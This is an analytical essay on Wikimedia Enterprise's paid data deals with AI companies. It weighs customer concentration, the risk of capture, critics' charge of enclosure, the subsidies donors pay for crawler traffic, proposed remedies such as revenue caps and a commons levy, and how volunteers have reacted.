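Wikipedia is nowhere near that position. If Enterprise had made no profit in 2024–25, the Foundation would still have ended the year with a surplus of nearly $12 million. Its reserves, which critics of its fundraising consider excessive, also make it easier to stand up to a customer. In June 2025 they were large enough to replace a lost $50 million contract for five years, though by the time it lost such a contract, the Foundation would probably have hired people with the money and would have to decide whether to keep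 them.

Nobody outside the Foundation can tell whether a large customer is emerging. The contracts are private, the annual report gives only total revenue, and the policy lets customers stay anonymous. Amazon and Meta had probably been paying for at least a year before the public heard about it. The Foundation justifies this anonymity by comparing customers to people who donate or reuse Wikipedia's content anonymously. The comparison is reasonable for a small startup but much less convincing for one of the world's largest companies, which would not be at risk if people learned that it buys encyclopedia data.

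The Foundation could show how concentrated Enterprise's income is, without naming any customer, by publishing the share that comes from its largest customer each year. American accounting rules require companies with publicly traded shares to disclose how much they earn from any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, but let them withhold the customer's name.

### What could a customer ask for?

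The most obvious worry is that a company could pay for more favorable articles. This would be hard to arrange, because the Foundation doesn't write the articles. If Amazon wanted a gentler passage about its warehouses, it would have to persuade volunteers, who get none of Enterprise's money and can see every change in the page's history. An Enterprise contract would also be an expensive way to seek influence, and nobody needs one to try to change an article. The Signpost's *Every view on the 25th anniversary of everything* (2026) cites an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which accused the public relations firm Portland Communications of rewriting Wikipedia "for governments and billionaires".

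A customer has a better chance of influencing the Foundation's own decisions, such as which features its engineers build, how tightly it limits the free services, or whom it criticises. There is little evidence on any of these, and the evidence on criticism is mixed.

*The "bigg" bosses* (Kolbe, Bri and HaeB, 2025) quotes a December 2025 interview in which Wales complained that donors weren't giving money "to subsidize OpenAI costing us a ton of money". Asked about legal action, he said he thought the Foundation's power to shame AI companies was probably strong. The Foundation's October 2026 statement about rogue agents was also about OpenAI. But OpenAI isn't known to be a customer, so neither the interview nor the statement shows that the Foundation would shame a company that pays it.

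The Foundation's court brief is better evidence against the idea that the deals have bought its silence. Microsoft is both an Enterprise customer and a defendant in the New York copyright case, and the Foundation told the judge that reproducing sources in chatbot answers is probably not fair use. Such a ruling could cost Microsoft a great deal. The Foundation did support Microsoft on training, but by 2024 it had already anticipated that courts might consider training fair use, as Kolbe and colleagues note, and Microsoft signed its contract in 2025 or early January 2026. Still, this is only one case, and Enterprise's income was small.

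### Are the deals a form of enclosure?

*Mining the commons*, a March 2026 essay by Pranay Khattar and Vasilis Kostakis of Tallinn University of Technology, compares the deals to enclosure. It still argues that AI companies should pay, and calls charging them "a minimal condition for reciprocity".

Khattar and Kostakis argue that people gave their work to Wikipedia on the understanding that no one could fence it off or dictate its terms. AI companies put that work into models they own and give nothing back. Volunteers can't allow public uses of their work while refusing corporate ones. If the Foundation comes to rely on money from a few of these companies, they can influence it by threatening to leave. In the view of Khattar and Kostakis, charging becomes enclosure when the terms are "opaque, concentrated, and negotiated without meaningful community oversight".

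The terms of the deals are opaque. Volunteers help choose some of the trustees but otherwise have no regular say in the contracts. It is also unknown whether most of the income comes from a few customers, which is a reason to want more disclosure.

But it is odd to call this enclosure when everyone can still use the articles. Khattar and Kostakis describe something closer to capture, in which an institution starts serving the companies that fund it. The remedy for capture is to limit what any one company pays and let people see the terms, whereas enclosure would call for reopening access.

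Enterprise's deals also aren't exclusive. It sells the same kind of feed to Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, which compete in search. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), a Greek summary of Tarkowski and Valdelli's paper, warns that exclusive licensing deals can end in outright enclosure. It cites Reddit and Stack Overflow, which earn money partly by restricting what others can take for free.

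A stronger version of the argument concerns speed. *Is Wikimedia a streamable data commons?*, a talk at Wikimania 2026, proposed thinking of Wikipedia's content as a flow of changes rather than a fixed dataset. If AI systems depend on that flow, a free monthly dump can't adequately replace a paid feed that delivers changes in seconds. The free edit stream weakens this objection for English Wikipedia, but the free APIs' limits are too low to keep every language current. The Foundation sets those limits and also earns money when companies outgrow them, so it has a conflict of interest. If it tightened them further after scraping had fallen, the charge of enclosure would be much more persuasive.

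Google became a customer for the Foundation's data in 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Open Future traces the idea of such deals to a strategy that the Wikimedia movement adopted in 2018, when the Foundation's chief executive was already arguing that companies benefiting from Wikipedia should invest in it. Khattar and Kostakis are therefore wrong to write that the Foundation began pursuing these deals only after scraping had become unsustainable and Wales had publicly urged AI companies to pay in November 2025.

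The Foundation had therefore chosen to sell data years earlier, partly to depend less on donations, whereas their account implies that a sudden crisis forced it to. The correct dates strengthen their complaint about secrecy, however, because some of the largest contracts had been in force for a long time before volunteers could discuss them.

### Have donors stopped subsidising the companies?

The Foundation argues that charging companies for heavy use means donors don't have to subsidise them. This is true of Enterprise, which earns more than it costs to run, but donors still help pay for the traffic of companies that scrape without paying.

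It is unclear how much of this subsidy goes to the big AI companies, and a contract with one of them does not stop other crawlers from using its name. Kolbe and colleagues quote Giuseppe Lavagetto, a Foundation engineer, as saying that most traffic labelled as coming from OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Meta's crawlers actually comes from impersonators using cloud providers.

The subsidy may also be smaller than the Foundation suggests. When a reader of The Signpost asked how much of the budget AI crawlers consume, HaeB, one of the article's writers, replied that nobody seemed to have calculated it and that it could be a tiny percentage. HaeB also pointed out that bots already made about 27% of page views in December 2020, well before the AI boom, compared with the 35% that the Foundation reported in 2025.

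One rough estimate of the staff time involved comes from a commenter in an August 2026 forum discussion, who said the Foundation's engineers spent 600 to 700 hours on emergency work against scrapers in the previous year. That is about a third of one full-time job, or roughly $80,000 if an engineer costs $250,000 a year. The estimate is unaudited and leaves out the time spent building permanent defences, which could be far greater. If it is even roughly right, donors are paying much more for new servers and better bot detection than for engineers to fight scrapers by hand.

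### Would the proposed remedies work?

Khattar and Kostakis propose several ways to protect Wikipedia while still charging AI companies. The simplest is to limit the share of the Foundation's budget that any one client may provide. A 5% limit would have been about $10 million in 2024–25, more than all of Enterprise's customers paid together, so adopting it now would cost nothing. If a company offered $20 million a year, the limit would become expensive, and the Foundation would find it much harder to adopt. Khattar and Kostakis also suggest capping whole sectors, but the existing 30% limit nearly does this because most of Enterprise's known customers are technology companies.

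They would also earmark the income for smaller language editions, contributor support and community governance. Small editions could use the help. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ reports that editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The Greenlandic edition's administrators closed it in September 2025, saying that AI-generated text was harming the language. Enterprise's $3.9 million profit, split among 50 editions, would give each about $78,000 a year, which could pay for training, events or a part-time coordinator.

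Under the current policy, though, all commercial income goes into the Foundation's general fund. Even if the Board changed that, earmarking might achieve little. If the Foundation already spent $4 million on small-language editions, it could pay for the same work with Enterprise's profit and move its own $4 million elsewhere. Those editions would gain only if the Foundation promised to keep up its existing spending.

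Community oversight is difficult to design, partly because customers would probably object to publishing the prices they pay, and a company that saw a rival paying less would ask for a discount. The Foundation could instead let a few elected volunteers read the contracts in confidence and report whether they contain unusual privileges. Other volunteers would have to trust these representatives, but would at least have chosen them.

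The most ambitious idea is a "commons levy" on high-volume AI use. The Foundation can't tax anyone, so a levy it ran itself would have to be a charge for using its servers. At $1 per 1,000 requests above a free allowance, Firecrawl would pay at most $36,000 a year for the 2 to 3 million requests a month it used to make. A company that trained a valuable model on one free data dump would pay nothing. Charging that company would take a law, and lawmakers would have to explain why it should pay for text that volunteers had already let everyone use.

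Something like a server charge already exists. The internet company Cloudflare sells a service that blocks AI crawlers unless their owners pay. In his December 2025 interview, Wales said the Foundation wasn't using it but might consider it. Creative Commons, whose licence Wikipedia uses, has raised concerns about such pay-to-crawl systems, according to Kolbe and colleagues. These systems would also be risky for Wikipedia's readers. One of the Foundation's own anti-crawler filters has already left a longtime editor with broken images and map links. Denying articles to programs whose owners hadn't paid would also be closer to enclosure than anything Enterprise does now.

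Khattar and Kostakis also want governments and philanthropists to share the cost, so that the Foundation relies less on companies. The Foundation took a small step in that direction in May 2026, when it joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026), which promotes open technology for public benefit, though membership doesn't guarantee any money. Government funding would also put independence at risk, since many governments have disliked how Wikipedia covers them.

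### What volunteers have said

Volunteers don't seem to have opposed Enterprise strongly when it began. Open Future reported in October 2021 that they had accepted the 30% cap as fair. The Signpost's coverage of the January 2026 announcement was similarly calm. It ran a short item headed "New AI training deal, same as the old license deal", which nobody discussed in the article's comments.

The harshest criticism came in August from the blogger Youssuff Quips (2026), in *Wikipedia Turned on its Volunteers. Now it's Coming for its Workers*. Quips calls Enterprise a "betrayal" because volunteers work for free while the Foundation sells companies privileged access to their work. Quips also argues that AI companies break the licence by failing to give credit or share their own text on the same terms, and that the Foundation helps them do it faster instead of objecting.

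The share-alike complaint deserves to be taken seriously, since volunteers did attach that condition to their work. But Youssuff Quips treats every chatbot answer that reuses article text as a violation, and the courts haven't decided whether that's true. The Foundation has also been less passive since then, as its October court brief shows.

Experienced editors defended Enterprise in a 57-comment forum thread with the same title. One, who claimed about 50,000 contributions to Wikimedia projects, called the accusation of betrayal "patently absurd", because without Enterprise companies would still take the text, put more load on the servers and pay nothing. Another, who supported the staff in their dispute with the Foundation, preferred Google to pay "so they don't slow down literally everybody else". Several other people in the thread had stopped donating. Some blamed the Foundation's treatment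 of its union and at least one blamed AI training, so their decisions can't all count as protests against the deals.

Volunteers have no real way to opt out. They can't withdraw the licence on what they have already written, and anyone who keeps editing has to license new text on the same terms. Youssuff Quips suggests copying Wikipedia to a new site with better protections, but the copied articles would still be under CC BY-SA, so AI companies could take them from there too. The new site could refuse to sell a fast feed, but it would then have to pay for the crawlers' traffic itself.

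Whether this is unfair depends on what volunteers thought they were agreeing to. The licence has always allowed commercial use, and some editors in the thread thought that settled the question. But someone who joined in 2005 could hardly have imagined a program that would absorb the whole encyclopedia and answer questions in its place. *Uniting and Reigniting Critical Wikimedia Research* (Jankowski et al., 2025) cites work from 2023 that describes contributors as "realienated" from their labour when others reuse it out of sight. That worry is about reuse in general, so ending the Enterprise contracts wouldn't remove it.

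These comments are a poor guide to what Wikipedia's roughly 250,000 volunteers think. People who comment on a news item or an angry blog post are self-selected, nearly all of these discussions were in English, and many participants weren't editors. For example, the discussion under Slashdot's *Wikipedia Signs AI Licensing Deals On Its 25th Birthday* (2026) included plenty of support for charging AI companies, but mostly from the site's general readership. Few commenters there described editing Wikipedia, and one of those who did said they had been banned for vandalism.

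Editors showed widespread anger during the staff dispute of 2026. After the Foundation dismissed several employees, some of them union organisers, more than 1,000 editors signed a pledge of solidarity, according to Beutler Ink, and many suggested an editing strike. The Foundation denied that it had dismissed anyone for union activity. The AI deals don't appear to have provoked anything comparable, which suggests that most active editors either accept them or don't care enough to organise. The lack of similar protest doesn't show which explanation is right, and a survey asking editors in several languages about Enterprise would be far more informative than another comment thread.
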